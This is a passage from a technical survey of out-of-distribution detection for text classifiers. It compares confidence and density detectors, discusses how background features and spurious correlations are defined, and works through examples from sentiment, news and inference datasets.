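Density values also depend on how the features are measured, a weakness the table does not show. Suppose the label feature is recorded as $\arctan u$ instead of $u$. This keeps the texts in the same order along the axis and loses no information, but it squeezes together the points far from zero. Confidence does not change, but the density at $(1, 0)$ doubles to 0.181 while the density at $(0, 0)$ remains 0.0965. The typical positive review now looks almost twice as familiar as the neutral one, whereas before it looked slightly less familiar.

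Li and colleagues point out that a detector really needs the odds that a text is OOD. By Bayes' rule these are

$$\frac{p(\text{OOD} \mid x)}{p(\text{ID} \mid x)} = \frac{p(x \mid \text{OOD})}{p(x \mid \text{ID})} \times \frac{p(\text{OOD})}{p(\text{ID})}.$$

Changing the coordinates multiplies both densities by the same factor, so the odds stay the same. But calculating the odds requires the density of OOD texts, which developers rarely know in advance. Densities over continuous embeddings depend on the coordinates, but a language model's probabilities don't, because they are assigned to discrete sequences of tokens.

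### The simulation with 200 features

Arora and colleagues tested their prediction on an artificial dataset with 200 features and two classes, each normally distributed. Because they had chosen the distributions, they could calculate the true confidence and density of every point, without the errors that come from training a model. They averaged the results over 20 trials.

The semantic-shift test used 40 of the 200 features as label features and varied how many of these the OOD data shared with the ID data. Both detectors were at chance when all 40 were shared and close to perfect when none were. In between, confidence generally did better. (The paper describes more overlap as a stronger semantic shift, but it must be a weaker one.) The background-shift test moved the OOD data along the background features. Density improved as the shift grew, while confidence stayed at chance throughout.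 The experiments on real texts showed broadly the same pattern.

A rough calculation shows why confidence has an advantage. Suppose each of the 40 label features averages $+1$ in one class and $-1$ in the other, the 160 background features average 0, and all variances are 1. In a semantic shift that keeps half the label features, the other 20 now average 0, and 20 former background features average $+1$ or $-1$. This moves each class mean by a squared distance of $20 + 20 = 40$. Moving the mean of each of the 160 background features by 0.5 produces a background shift of the same size, since $160 \times 0.5^2 = 40$.

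| Shift | AUROC of confidence | AUROC of density |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the label features replaced | 99% | 90% |
| Every background feature moved by 0.5 | 50% | 90% |

Density depends only on the size of the shift here, so it detects both shifts equally well. Confidence depends only on the sum of the 40 original label features. In the positive class, the semantic shift lowers the average of this sum from 40 to 20, a drop of 3.2 standard deviations (the standard deviation is 6.3). Density depends on the squared deviations of all 200 features, which add up to about 200 for an ID point, with a standard deviation of 20. The shift adds 40 to this total, or two standard deviations. Confidence detects the semantic shift better because it leaves out the random variation in features that don't affect the label.

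With this many features, the point with the highest density is very unusual. The squared deviations add up to 0 at the exact mean of a class, but to between 140 and 260 for almost every real ID point. A density detector would still rate the mean as more familiar than any of those points. Li and colleagues note more generally that a high-density region can contain very few samples. Perplexity can have a similar problem, because a review made up entirely of the most predictable words would score better than any review a person is likely to write.

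The simulation used exact probabilities, but a real classifier has to learn which features to ignore. In *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Difference Space*, Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained a linear classifier on an artificial dataset with four classes and four features. The class centres were at $(\pm 2, \pm 2, 2, 2)$, so the first two features separated the classes and the last two were background. Before training, they rotated the data so that each input number mixed all four features. The classifier still learned to ignore the background. When they moved OOD points along the background features alone, confidence had an AUROC of 50.5% to 51.6%, close to chance. When they placed the OOD points halfway between two classes, the AUROC rose to between 78.4% and 79.5%, and moving the background as well made little difference.

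A classifier's task determines which features it learns to ignore. Long and colleagues also trained two classifiers on DomainNet, the image collection that Hsu and colleagues used, one to name the object in each picture and one to name the picture's style. They then added pictures of new objects in familiar styles. The object classifier's confidence detected these pictures with an AUROC of 75%, and the style classifier's confidence did so with an AUROC of 51%. In principle, the same applies to text. The subject of a review is background for a classifier that predicts the verdict, but a label feature for one that predicts the subject.

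### What a classifier ignores may still vary with the class

Long and colleagues define the semantic part of the input as the set of directions in which the class means differ, rather than listing features one by one. With two classes there is only one such direction, the line from one mean to the other. In the 200-feature example, the only label feature is therefore the sum of the 40 that Arora and colleagues count separately.

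Both ways of dividing the features satisfy all four assumptions, so the assumptions don't determine which features are background. Suppose reviewers grow kinder about acting and harsher about plots, so that ten of the 40 features rise by 1 and ten others fall by 1, leaving their sum unchanged. This is a semantic shift if all 40 are label features, but a background shift if the only label feature is their sum. Confidence can't detect the change in either case, because it depends on the sum.

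A real classifier also disregards some information that depends on the label. In *CORE*, Yang, Kim and Bahk (2026) studied the embeddings inside trained image classifiers. Such a classifier calculates the logit of a class by multiplying the embedding by a list of weights for that class, so only the part of the embedding that points in the direction of the weights affects the logit. They separated this part from the rest of the embedding, using the weights of the predicted class.

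Familiar images of the same class tended to have remainders pointing in a similar direction, so the remainder is not background in Arora and colleagues' sense, which would look the same in every class. The remainders of OOD images were less likely to match those of familiar images. When Yang, Kim and Bahk combined a score for this match with one based on the logits, the average AUROC over five combinations of model and dataset rose from 80.6% to 84.9%. The logits of the other classes can still depend on the remainder, so the classifier does not discard it completely. But the results suggest that detectors can use class-related information that confidence largely does not reflect.

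### The missing assumption

The derivation of $p(y \mid x) = p(y \mid s)$ replaced $p(s, b \mid y)$ with $p(s \mid y)\,p(b \mid y)$. This is correct if label features and background features are independent within each class, so that among positive reviews, say, a review's subject is unrelated to its wording. The stated assumptions make them independent only over all reviews taken together. The simulation made the features independent within each class, so it could not reveal that this assumption was missing.

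A small example does. Let $s$ and $b$ each be $+1$ or $-1$, independently and with equal probability, and let

$$p(y = 1 \mid s, b) = 0.5 + 0.2s + 0.2sb.$$

| $s$ | $b$ | $p(y = 1 \mid s, b)$ | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| −1 | +1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| +1 | −1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| −1 | −1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The example meets all four assumptions. The features $s$ and $b$ are separate and independent. Averaged over $s$, the probability that $y = 1$ is 0.5 for either value of $b$, so $b$ is independent of the label. Averaged over $b$, it is 0.7 when $s = +1$ and 0.3 when $s = -1$, so $s$ is a label feature. According to the derivation, confidence should be 0.7 for every text, but it is 0.9 when $b = +1$ and 0.5 when $b = -1$.

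The effect on detectors is the reverse of what the model predicts. Suppose a background shift leaves only texts with $b = -1$. Half of the ID texts then have higher confidence than every OOD text, and the other half tie with them. Counting a tie as half a correct ranking, confidence has an AUROC of 75%. If the shift leaves only texts with $b = +1$, the AUROC is 25%, because the OOD texts now have higher confidence on average than the ID texts. Density has an AUROC of 50% in both cases, because all four combinations have a probability of 1/4 and so every text has the same density.

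Assuming that label features and background features are independent within each class would repair the derivation, but given the other assumptions, this is equivalent to the conclusion, $p(y \mid s, b) = p(y \mid s)$. Confidence does not depend on the background as long as the background never changes what the label features indicate about the label.

### "Unpredictable" plots and "unpredictable" steering

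In language, the background often does change this. Turney (2002), in *Thumbs Up or Thumbs Down?*, noted that "unpredictable" can be praise for a film's plot but a complaint about a car's steering. Suppose a website receives equal numbers of film and car reviews. Let $s$ be $+1$ if a review says "unpredictable" and $-1$ if it says "predictable", and let $b$ be $+1$ for films and $-1$ for cars. With $p(y = 1 \mid s, b) = 0.5 + 0.1s + 0.3sb$, the chances of a positive verdict are:

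| | Film | Car |
|---|---|---|
| "Unpredictable" | 90% | 30% |
| "Predictable" | 10% | 70% |

If both words are equally common in both kinds of review, this example also meets the four assumptions. Half the film reviews and half the car reviews are positive, so the subject of a review is a background feature. But a classifier that ignored the subject would treat "unpredictable" as mild praise and misclassify 70% of the car reviews that use the word. Turney dealt with the problem by scoring pairs of words, such as "unpredictable steering", so that the adjective kept some of its context.

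Negation can have the same effect. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, analysed a toy grammar that produces sentences like "the pizza was delicious" and "the pizza wasn't delicious". Suppose positive and negative sentences are equally common, and 20% of each contain negation. Negation is then independent of both the verdict and whether the adjective is favourable. The adjective does vary with the verdict, since favourable adjectives appear in 80% of positive sentences and 20% of negative ones. The four assumptions therefore make negation a background feature, although adding it to a sentence reverses the verdict. The exact confidence is 100% with or without negation, so a confidence detector would miss a rise in negated sentences, as Arora and colleagues predict, but a classifier that ignored negation would get some verdicts wrong.

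Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, allow for such interactions by dividing a text into three parts. In their film review example, one part reflects the reviewer's verdict but not the genre, another reflects the genre but not the verdict, and the third reflects both. They imagine that the actor Adam Sandler tends to appear in good comedies but in bad films of other genres. "Sandler" would then suggest a positive verdict in a review of a comedy and a negative one elsewhere, so it belongs in the third part, which the two-part model lacks. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) argues that such cases are not rare, because among the features people call spurious in language tasks, those that can affect the correct label are more common than those that merely happen to accompany it.

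Long and colleagues also give a second, more general definition, which counts a feature as semantic whenever the correct label depends on it, even if only in combination with other features. In the examples above, negation and the subject of a review are both semantic by this definition. Their first definition, based on the class means, makes both background because neither differs on average between positive and negative texts.

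### Shifts that change both parts

Arora and colleagues acknowledge that dividing a text into disjoint components is a simplification. Real shifts usually change both label features and background features, so they classify a shift by whichever change is more prominent.

Long and colleagues' images show that how well a shift is detected can depend heavily on how much label and background features are mixed. A new drawing style should be a background shift for a classifier that names objects. The classifier's confidence scores were barely better than chance for detecting clip art, with an AUROC of 53%, but reached 80% for quick doodles. The doodles were probably easier to detect because they also changed the label features. The classifier named 62% of the objects correctly in clip art, compared with 71% in the styles it had trained on, but only 15% in doodles, compared with 69% in familiar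 styles. The doodles had evidently lost many of the shapes and textures that it used to recognise objects.

In the model, one could decide which change is more prominent by calculation. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far a new distribution $p'$ has moved from an old one $p$. If the two parts are independent both before and after the shift, it is a sum:

$$D(p' \,\|\, p) = D(p'_s \,\|\, p_s) + D(p'_b \,\|\, p_b).$$

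The larger term would identify the dominant shift. For the slang tweet about a film, the calculation would require one list of numbers for the verdict and another for the style, and the word "slapped" would have to be represented in both.

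## Why topic, vocabulary and label are hard to separate in text

Many words, like "slapped", have more than one role, and which role counts depends first of all on what the classifier has to predict.

### One word under two tasks

Suppose a sports website trains two classifiers on the same comments about football and tennis matches. The verdict classifier predicts whether a comment is positive or negative, and the sport classifier predicts which sport it is about. "Goalkeeper" is about equally common in fans' praise and in their complaints, so for the verdict classifier it is a background word. For the sport classifier it is strong evidence of the label "football". When new kinds of text arrive, the two classifiers can therefore face different kinds of shift:

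| New texts | Verdict classifier | Sport classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Restaurant reviews | Background shift | Semantic shift |
| Neutral reports of football and tennis matches | Semantic shift | Background shift |
| Bus timetables | Semantic shift | Semantic shift |

The label-set rule and the label-feature rule give the same result for every entry. A restaurant review gives a verdict but isn't about a sport, and a neutral match report covers a sport without giving a verdict.

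Whether the difference between two datasets is a background shift or a semantic shift depends on the task. Arora and colleagues count the move from IMDB's film reviews to Yelp's reviews of businesses as a background shift, because the task is to predict sentiment and both collections contain positive and negative reviews. If the task were to predict a film's genre, the same move would be a semantic shift, because a review of a dentist has no film genre.

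In one experiment with Amazon product reviews, Veitch and colleagues trained a classifier to predict a review's score. In others, the classifier had to ignore the score and predict whether readers found the review helpful or whether the product was an item of clothing. Veitch and colleagues leave the analyst to decide which associations a classifier should ignore in each application.

Eisenstein gives every sentence in his toy grammar two labels, a sentiment and a target. In "the pizza was amazing", the subject alone determines the target and the rest of the sentence determines the sentiment, so switching tasks changes which part determines the label. Real sentences are harder to divide. "Unplayable" is praise for a tennis serve and a complaint about a waterlogged football pitch, so it can be evidence for both of the website's classifiers.

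### New classes and new words

Keeping the task the same does not separate meaning from vocabulary, because texts from a new class usually contain new words. Arora and colleagues measured how well word counts alone distinguish ID texts from OOD texts. They trained a logistic regression, which gives each word a weight and adds the weights up, on 80% of the test data and scored it on the remaining 20%. They called this detector an oracle because its training data included OOD examples, which a real detector would not have. They meant its score as an estimate of the best result any detector could achieve.

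Arora and colleagues ran one of their tests on DBPedia, a collection of short texts from Wikipedia in 14 classes. *Text Understanding from Scratch* (2015) introduced the collection, with classes chosen not to overlap. Arora and colleagues treated the first four classes as ID, which *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (2026) lists as companies, educational institutions, artists and athletes. The unseen classes include villages, animals, plants, albums and films.

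The oracle separated the seen classes from the unseen ones with an AUROC of 99.6%, probably relying mostly on words like "species", "village" and "album". The unseen classes differ from the seen ones in both meaning and vocabulary, so a detector's success on this test doesn't show which of the two it responds to. A detector that rejected any text containing the word "album" would do well on the unseen albums, but it would also reject an article about a record company that contains the word, even though that article belongs to a seen class.

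The oracle had an advantage, though, because it used OOD examples to identify the relevant words. Without such examples, classifier confidence reached 88.8% on the same test and perplexity only 75.4%. An article about a new company also contains unfamiliar words, such as the names of its founders and products, and perplexity doesn't take into account that "species" matters more than a founder's surname.

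Background shifts are just as easy to detect from the words. The oracle scored between 96.7% and 100% on the twelve pairs of datasets that Arora and colleagues used to test changes of domain. By word counts alone, the new classes in DBPedia look much like a change of domain.

The oracle did much worse on news. Arora and colleagues treated the five most common categories in a collection of HuffPost articles as ID and the other 36 as OOD. The oracle's AUROC was only 72.0%, lower than the 78.9% of plain classifier confidence, which used no OOD examples. To catch 95% of the OOD articles, the oracle had to reject 80% of the ID ones, compared with 1.3% on DBPedia.

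Part of the difficulty is that the news categories overlap. In a later version of the collection, described in *News Category Dataset* (Misra, 2022), the five largest categories are Politics, Wellness, Entertainment, Travel, and Style & Beauty. "Healthy Living" is a separate category from "Wellness" and makes up about 6% of the articles outside the top five. An article about sleeping badly could be in either. If HuffPost's editors filed it under "Healthy Living", it counts as OOD, and a classifier that confidently labels it "Wellness" has failed to detect a semantic shift, even though most readers would say the label is right.

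The oracle's low score means individual words are only a weak guide to whether a news article belongs to a seen category. Since confidence did better, the fine-tuned RoBERTa classifier must have picked up something the weighted word counts missed, perhaps from word order or from pretraining. The words may still contain more information than the oracle found, because logistic regression can't use combinations of words and had to learn thousands of weights from a limited number of short texts. The same limits applied to film reviews edited to reverse the verdict, where the oracle scored 77.5%.

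### Words that correlate with a label

Even when the task is fixed and no new class appears, it can be hard to say which words are background. For example, the correct label for "Spielberg's new film is not amazing" is negative. If most reviewers on the film website liked Spielberg's earlier films, then "Spielberg" and "amazing" are both associated with positive labels in the training data, while "not" is associated with negative ones.

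Several groups of researchers have proposed criteria for deciding which correlations of this kind a classifier should use. They wanted to find misleading correlations, not to define background shift, but each criterion can also be used to decide whether a word is background.

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, propose the strictest one. They define a competency problem as a task in which no single feature says anything about the label. With two labels, this means

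$$p(y \mid x_i) = \tfrac{1}{2} \quad \text{for every feature } x_i,$$

where a feature is usually the presence of one word. They argue that tasks requiring language understanding should have this property, because a competent reader knows that "amazing" can appear under negation or in sarcasm and would not judge a review by that word alone. On this view, every correlation between a single word and the label is spurious.

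Real reviews clearly don't meet the condition. Gardner and colleagues model the reason as a bias in how people produce data. A writer draws texts from a balanced distribution, but on drawing a negative text that contains "amazing", discards it with probability $r$ and draws again. Among the texts with "amazing" that survive, the share of positive ones is

$$\frac{0.5}{0.5 + 0.5(1 - r)} = \frac{1}{2 - r}.$$

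If the writer discards half of these negative texts, the positive share rises to 67%. Collecting more data from the same writers does not bring the share back to 50%, and it makes the imbalance easier to detect. For example, if 55% of the texts containing some word are positive, that share is two standard errors from 50% with 400 such texts and ten standard errors with 10,000.

Gardner and colleagues tested whether each of the 28,000 words in SNLI is associated with a label. SNLI is a collection of sentence pairs labelled by whether the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. Testing so many words requires a strict threshold of about five standard errors, but many words still exceeded it. The words "for" and "to" showed the strongest evidence of association with the "neither" label. The researchers also gave single words to a model fine-tuned on SNLI. The 50 words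 most strongly associated with a label raised that label's probability by 8 to 15 percentage points more than the 50 least associated words did. Single words are unnatural inputs, so the effect in whole sentences may differ.

Gardner and colleagues apply to single words the same condition that Arora and colleagues impose on background features. In a dataset that met this condition, every word would be background, including "amazing" and "not", and only combinations of words would be label features. In a large real dataset, even "for" could fail to meet it and count as a label feature. Neither result is a useful way to divide a film review. Gardner and colleagues also accept that relying on "amazing" is useful for a system whose only purpose is to classify reviews accurately.

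Extending Gardner and colleagues' condition from single words to longer phrases doesn't help. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) gives a training set of four texts: "very good" and "not bad" are positive, and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each of the four words appears once with each label, so the set meets the condition. But a classifier could memorise the pairs, and it would then wrongly label "not very good" as positive because it contains "very good". Balancing pairs of words would remove this shortcut, but the same problem then arises with longer phrases. Once every combination up to the length of the longest text is balanced, a classifier has nothing left to learn the label from.

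### Changing a word and keeping the label

Another way to tell whether a word is background or a label feature is to replace it and check whether the correct label changes. Replacing "Spielberg" with another director's name leaves the example sentence negative, but replacing "not" with "truly" makes it positive. By this test, the director's name is background, even though it correlates with the label, and "not" is a label feature.

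Eisenstein showed that the two criteria are independent. Suppose 40% of the sentences in his toy grammar are favourable to pizza, 40% are unfavourable to sushi, 10% are unfavourable to pizza and 10% are favourable to sushi. A sentence about pizza is then positive 80% of the time, so "pizza" is informative, but swapping it for "sushi" never changes the sentiment.

A word can also affect the label without predicting it on its own. If half of the positive sentences and half of the negative ones contain negation, "delicious" and "wasn't" each appear equally often in both, yet changing either word reverses the sentiment. Real text rarely has this balance, because people don't negate half of their sentences. Eisenstein therefore thinks Gardner and colleagues were wrong to blame correlations between single words and labels mainly on annotators' biases. Ordinary grammar produces these correlations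 unless negation is perfectly balanced.

Correlation between features and labels can be calculated from the training data, but by this measure "pizza" counts as a label feature and negation can count as background. Asking whether changing a feature would change the label gives more sensible answers. However, this requires creating altered texts and finding someone who can judge their labels.

Veitch and colleagues turned this idea into a formal requirement for classifiers, which they call counterfactual invariance. Let $Z$ be something that should not affect the prediction, such as the director of the film, and let $X(z)$ be the text that would have existed if $Z$ had been $z$ and everything else had stayed the same. A classifier $f$ is counterfactually invariant to $Z$ if

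$$f(X(z)) = f(X(z')) \quad \text{for all } z, z'.$$

For the example sentence, the prediction has to stay the same whichever director's name appears. Researchers can check this in a few cases by editing texts. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) calls this an invariance test and contrasts it with a sensitivity test, in which researchers make the smallest edit that should reverse the label, such as deleting "not".

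Since nobody can observe every counterfactual text, Veitch and colleagues derived conditions that researchers can test on ordinary data. The right condition depends on whether the label causes the text or the text causes the label. When the label causes the text, an invariant classifier's predictions must be independent of $Z$ within each label. For example, let $Z$ be the director, and suppose reviewers liked 80% of Spielberg's films and 40% of other directors' films, and wrote their reviews to express those opinions. A classifier that is always right predicts "positive" for 80% of the Spielberg reviews and 40% of the others, so its predictions depend on the director overall. But among positive reviews, it predicts "positive" every time for both groups. Requiring its predictions to be independent of the director overall would force it to make mistakes.

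Sometimes the text causes the label, as when readers vote on whether a review is helpful. In that case, if the correlation between $Z$ and the label comes from a common cause and not from how the data were selected, an invariant classifier's predictions must be independent of $Z$ overall. This independence is necessary for invariance but does not guarantee it.

Veitch and colleagues tested this on the helpfulness of Amazon reviews. They set separate vote thresholds for calling positive and negative reviews helpful, so that only 30% of the positive reviews in the training data were helpful and only 30% of the negative ones were unhelpful. An ordinary fine-tuned classifier learned to use the sentiment, and it did worse than chance when they moved the thresholds so that both figures were 80%. Penalizing predictions during training for depending on sentiment overall made the classifier much more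 robust, but somewhat less accurate under the original thresholds.

Moving the thresholds in this experiment changed the labels but not the texts, so no detector that uses only the text could have identified the shift.

Counterfactual invariance gives a usable definition of background once someone has chosen a $Z$ that should not matter, but it can also exclude useful features. Veitch and colleagues point out that an enthusiastic reviewer might write a longer and more detailed review, which readers find more helpful. The reviewer's sentiment causes the extra detail, so a classifier invariant to sentiment cannot use it, even if detail makes reviews more helpful on every website.

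### Necessary words and sufficient words

Joshi, Pan and He, in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, split the question about changing a word into two. The probability of necessity is the chance that a text with label $y$ loses that label when something else replaces the word:

$$\text{PN} = P(\text{label is no longer } y \text{ after replacing } x_i \mid \text{text contains } x_i \text{ and has label } y).$$

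The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the word gives a text the label:

$$\text{PS} = P(\text{label becomes } y \text{ after adding } x_i \mid \text{text lacks } x_i \text{ and has another label}).$$

They define a feature's spuriousness as $1 - \text{PS}$, so every feature that doesn't settle the label by itself is spurious to some degree. A classifier should ignore spurious features with low necessity, because they are irrelevant to the label. It has to use those with high necessity, together with the rest of the text, because they help determine the label.

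In "Spielberg's new film is not amazing", the name "Spielberg" has a necessity and a sufficiency of about zero for the negative verdict. "Not" has high necessity but low sufficiency, since adding it to a positive review often leaves the review positive ("I could not look away"). The necessity of "amazing" depends on the word that replaces it, since "not great" is still negative but "not bad" is mildly positive.

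Joshi and colleagues estimated necessity for three features of sentence pairs. They had a language model replace each feature in 20 randomly chosen examples, then relabelled the results themselves. Negation scored 0.8, word overlap between the two sentences scored 0.7, and punctuation scored 0. The first two values are rough because there were so few examples, but both are far above the score for punctuation.

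Of the criteria discussed here, low necessity combined with low sufficiency comes closest to what people usually mean by background. But estimating it requires human judgement for each feature, and the answer can vary from text to text. Joshi and colleagues note that a film title is usually irrelevant to the reviewer's verdict, but it matters in "This movie was on a similar level as Titanic". The probabilities of necessity and sufficiency also apply to one feature at a time, whereas moving from film reviews to book reviews changes hundreds of words at once.

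They also ran an experiment that shows why the distinction between necessary and irrelevant features matters. They balanced a set of sentence pairs so that every label was equally common among pairs with high word overlap, and likewise among pairs with low overlap. This made overlap independent of the label, and so a background feature by Arora and colleagues' definition. But a model trained only on high-overlap pairs did poorly on low-overlap ones, especially when the first sentence entailed the second. When they repeated the experiment with punctuation instead of overlap, performance hardly changed.

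Their explanation is that different amounts of overlap call for different kinds of reasoning. Recognizing that "It stayed cold for the whole week" entails "It stayed cold for the entire week" only requires knowing that "whole" and "entire" mean the same. Inferring "He stays in a cold place" from "He lives in the northern part of Canada" requires knowing that northern Canada is cold. So a change in a feature that is statistically background can still make the task much harder.

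Holding one feature of a text fixed while changing the rest is also hard. Joshi and colleagues tested a fine-tuned RoBERTa model on two sets of sentence pairs with high word overlap, in which the first sentence did not entail the second. The model got 94% right in one set and 56% in the other. The harder set contained constructions that were rare in training, such as "Probably the artists saw the authors", so the difference in accuracy cannot be attributed to word overlap.

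### Where the criteria disagree

The table applies the criteria to the example sentence. The last column gives necessity and sufficiency for the negative verdict.

| Word | Correlation in the training data | Can replacing it change the verdict? | Necessity and sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Spielberg" | With positive verdicts | No | Both about zero |
| "not" | With negative verdicts | Yes | High necessity, low sufficiency |
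| "amazing" | With positive verdicts | Yes | Necessity depends on the replacement, low sufficiency |

Gardner and colleagues treat the correlations of "Spielberg", "not" and "amazing" with the verdict as spurious. Eisenstein would concentrate on "Spielberg", because the name has no effect on the verdict and its correlation could easily reverse on another website, while "amazing" is unlikely to change its meaning. He concedes that neither correlation nor invariance can distinguish "not" from "amazing", although only "amazing" expresses an opinion by itself. He suggests that comparing tasks might help if researchers prefer features that bear directly on only a few labels, since "amazing" matters to fewer tasks than negation does.

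Joshi and colleagues object to both of the earlier approaches because a classifier should depend on "not". It is wrong to require that the word carry no information, and adding or removing it can change the verdict. They also point out that the main results of Veitch and colleagues assume correlations like that of "Spielberg" and argue that features like "not" are more common in language tasks.

Schwartz and Stanovsky defend some of the correlations that fail in unusual contexts. They argue that understanding language requires default assumptions, and that a model trained on perfectly balanced data would not learn them. For example, when people are asked who the president of the United States is, they assume the question is about the present, although the answer would be different for 2019 or for a television series. This argument would be a reason to let a classifier for the film website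 treat "amazing" as praise until the context suggests otherwise.

The disagreement is partly about aims. Gardner and colleagues want to test whether a model understands how words combine, so a useful shortcut gets in their way. Someone running a website that needs correct labels has no reason to give up the shortcut while it works. Eisenstein concludes that spurious correlations can't be meaningfully defined without knowledge of the task. The same seems to hold for background features, since any criterion that gives sensible answers for "not" relies on someone who knows how the label would change.

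### Information outside the text or lost from it

Even someone who knows the task well may not be able to infer the label from the text. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026), in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, argue that this undermines the common covariate-shift assumption that $p(y \mid x)$ stays the same when the distribution of inputs changes. Some variables that affect the label are missing from the text, such as who wrote it or who labelled it. Others are in the text but are lost when a model converts the text into numbers.

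A variable missing from the text can change $p(y \mid x)$ even if nobody changes how they use words. Suppose "It was fine, I suppose" expresses a positive opinion 80% of the time when British reviewers write it and 30% of the time when American reviewers do. If British reviewers write 90% of these comments on one website and American reviewers write the rest, the probability of a positive label is $0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.3 = 75\%$. On another website, where British reviewers write only 10% of them, it is 35%, even though each group means the same thing by the sentence on both websites.

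Information lost in the representation has the same effect. "Good, not bad" and "bad, not good" have identical word counts. If the positive phrase is more common on one website and the negative phrase on another, the probability of a positive label given those word counts differs between the websites, even though each phrase has the same label on both.

Write $X$ for the text, $h(X)$ for the model's representation of it, $Z$ for the variables outside the text, and $\ell$ for the model's error. Lin and colleagues assume that the average error is the same in the old distribution $P$ and the new distribution $Q$ once everything is known:

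$$\mathbb{E}_P[\ell \mid X, Z] = \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell \mid X, Z].$$

Standard methods for predicting a model's performance on new data need the same equation to hold with $h(X)$ in place of $X$ and $Z$. These methods give more weight to old examples that resemble the new data, and resemblance is something they can judge only through $h(X)$. When the equation fails, the estimate is biased. Lin and colleagues bound the size of the bias by

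$$\rho\, C_Y\, C_D\, \sigma\, \nu.$$

Here $C_Y$ measures how much the omitted variables would help predict the model's errors, $C_D$ measures how much they would help tell the two distributions apart, and $\rho$ measures how strongly these two contributions are correlated. Researchers can estimate $\sigma$ and $\nu$ from the data, but they must make assumptions about the other three because these depend on unrecorded variables.

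Their main experiment tested OpenAI's language model GPT-4.1 on problems from high-school mathematics competitions. The old data were the original problems, which the model had probably seen in training. The new data were two sets of altered problems, one with changes to surface details such as the numbers and the other with changes to the reasoning required. The standard estimate overstated the model's true performance on both sets, and by more when the reasoning had changed.

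Lin and colleagues then worked out how strong the omitted variables would have to be to explain the gap. They repeated this with several representations of the problems, from simple word lists to RoBERTa and GPT-4.1 itself. In every case, the omitted variables had to be much stronger for the problems with altered reasoning. Errors in the estimation method could also contribute to the gap, so these strengths are best used to compare the two sets.

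The quantity $\nu^2$ equals 1 when a representation reveals no difference between the old and new problems. For the problems with altered reasoning, it was much larger with GPT-4.1 than with the other representations, most of which gave values close to 1. RoBERTa's embeddings therefore barely distinguished these problems from the originals. A detector that measured distances between those embeddings would probably accept most of the altered problems as familiar, even though they need different solutions.

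## Domain, genre, register and surface form as kinds of background

A background shift can make a text look unfamiliar in many ways without changing the correct answer, unlike an altered mathematics problem that looks familiar but needs a new solution. In *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, Arora and colleagues count domain, genre, formality, spelling errors, length and sentence templates as background. Linguists have separate names for several of these but don't agree on what the names mean.

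### Six kinds of background

In linguistics, a text's domain is its subject field, such as applied science or the arts. *Genres, Registers, Text Types, Domains, and Styles* (Lee, 2001) distinguishes domain from genre, a category of texts, such as novels, sermons or recipes, that a culture recognises by purpose and audience.

A register is the language typical of a situation. *Register, Genre, and Style*, by Biber and Conrad, gives the example of conversation, where "I", "you" and questions are common because the speakers are addressing each other. News reports use these much less often. Registers usually differ in how often they use particular features, and few have words or constructions found nowhere else.

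A dialect belongs to a group of speakers, such as the people of one region, social class or ethnic group. Lee uses "style" to mean how an individual uses language. Surface form covers length, spelling and any template that a person or program filled in to produce the text.

Each kind can change without affecting the label, but each can also change the label or how people express it:

| Kind | Label unaffected | Label or its expression affected |
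|---|---|---|
| Domain | "The best I've seen" becomes "the best I've read" | "Cold" is a complaint about soup but praise for beer |
| Genre | A critic repeats a published verdict in a letter to a friend | In a job reference, "punctual" with no other praise can be a warning |
| Register | "I was bored" becomes "The film fails to hold the attention" | "Unremarkable" is good news in an X-ray report but a criticism in a film review |
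| Dialect | "Colour" becomes "color" | "Quite good" is often fainter praise in British than in American English |
| Individual style | A reviewer prefers long sentences | A reviewer uses "masterpiece" sarcastically |
| Surface form | "Excellent" becomes "excelent" | A typo turns "I do not recommend it" into "I do now recommend it" |

A change of domain or dialect is therefore not necessarily a background shift. It depends on how the change affects the label, which varies by task.

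### Where the definitions conflict

Genre and register are the hardest to separate. Lee notes that one linguist lists recipes under both, and that Biber used "genre" as the general term in 1988 but "register" in 1995. Lee treats them as two views of the same texts, where "register" refers to the language and "genre" to the category. Wills and affidavits, for example, are two genres that share a legal register. Obituaries are a genre with no fixed register, since some are solemn and others funny.

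Biber and Conrad define these terms differently. Their genre perspective concerns the conventional structure of a complete text, such as how a letter begins and ends. They use "style" only for choices that reflect aesthetic preference rather than the needs of the situation.

Formality has been treated as a matter of style, register and genre. Lee calls it perhaps the most important feature of style, but also speaks of a formal register. *What's in a Domain?* (van der Wees, Bisazza and colleagues, 2015) gives formal and informal text as examples of genres. A reported "change of genre" could therefore mean a move from novels to poems or from formal emails to casual ones.

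"Domain" is even less precise in natural language processing (NLP). Ramponi and Plank (2020), in *Neural Unsupervised Domain Adaptation in NLP*, give the formal definition of a domain as a feature space and a distribution $P(X)$ over it. Under this definition, any change in $P(X)$ creates a new domain, even if the change comes from a new class. In practice, they write, researchers usually mean a coherent type of corpus, as determined by the dataset they have. Van der Wees, Bisazza and Monz (2015), in *Translation Model Adaptation Using Genre-Revealing Text Features*, likewise observe that most methods for adapting translation systems rely on a text's source or on hand-assigned labels for parts of a corpus.

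A text's origin is an unreliable guide to its content. Ramponi and Plank note that researchers have almost always treated the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of annotated Wall Street Journal text, as news, although it includes reviews and some prose. Lee found that many files in the British National Corpus with "lecture" in their titles were actually classroom discussions or small seminars.

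Two datasets from the same website can also differ so much that the website's name is too broad a description of either. In *What to do about non-standard (or non-canonical) language in NLP*, Plank (2016) trained programs on Wall Street Journal text to label words by part of speech. The best program labelled 97.9% of words correctly in other Wall Street Journal text and 92.2% in emails. It labelled 92.3% correctly in one collection of tweets, where 28% of the words were absent from the training data, but only 67.2% in another, where 52% were absent.

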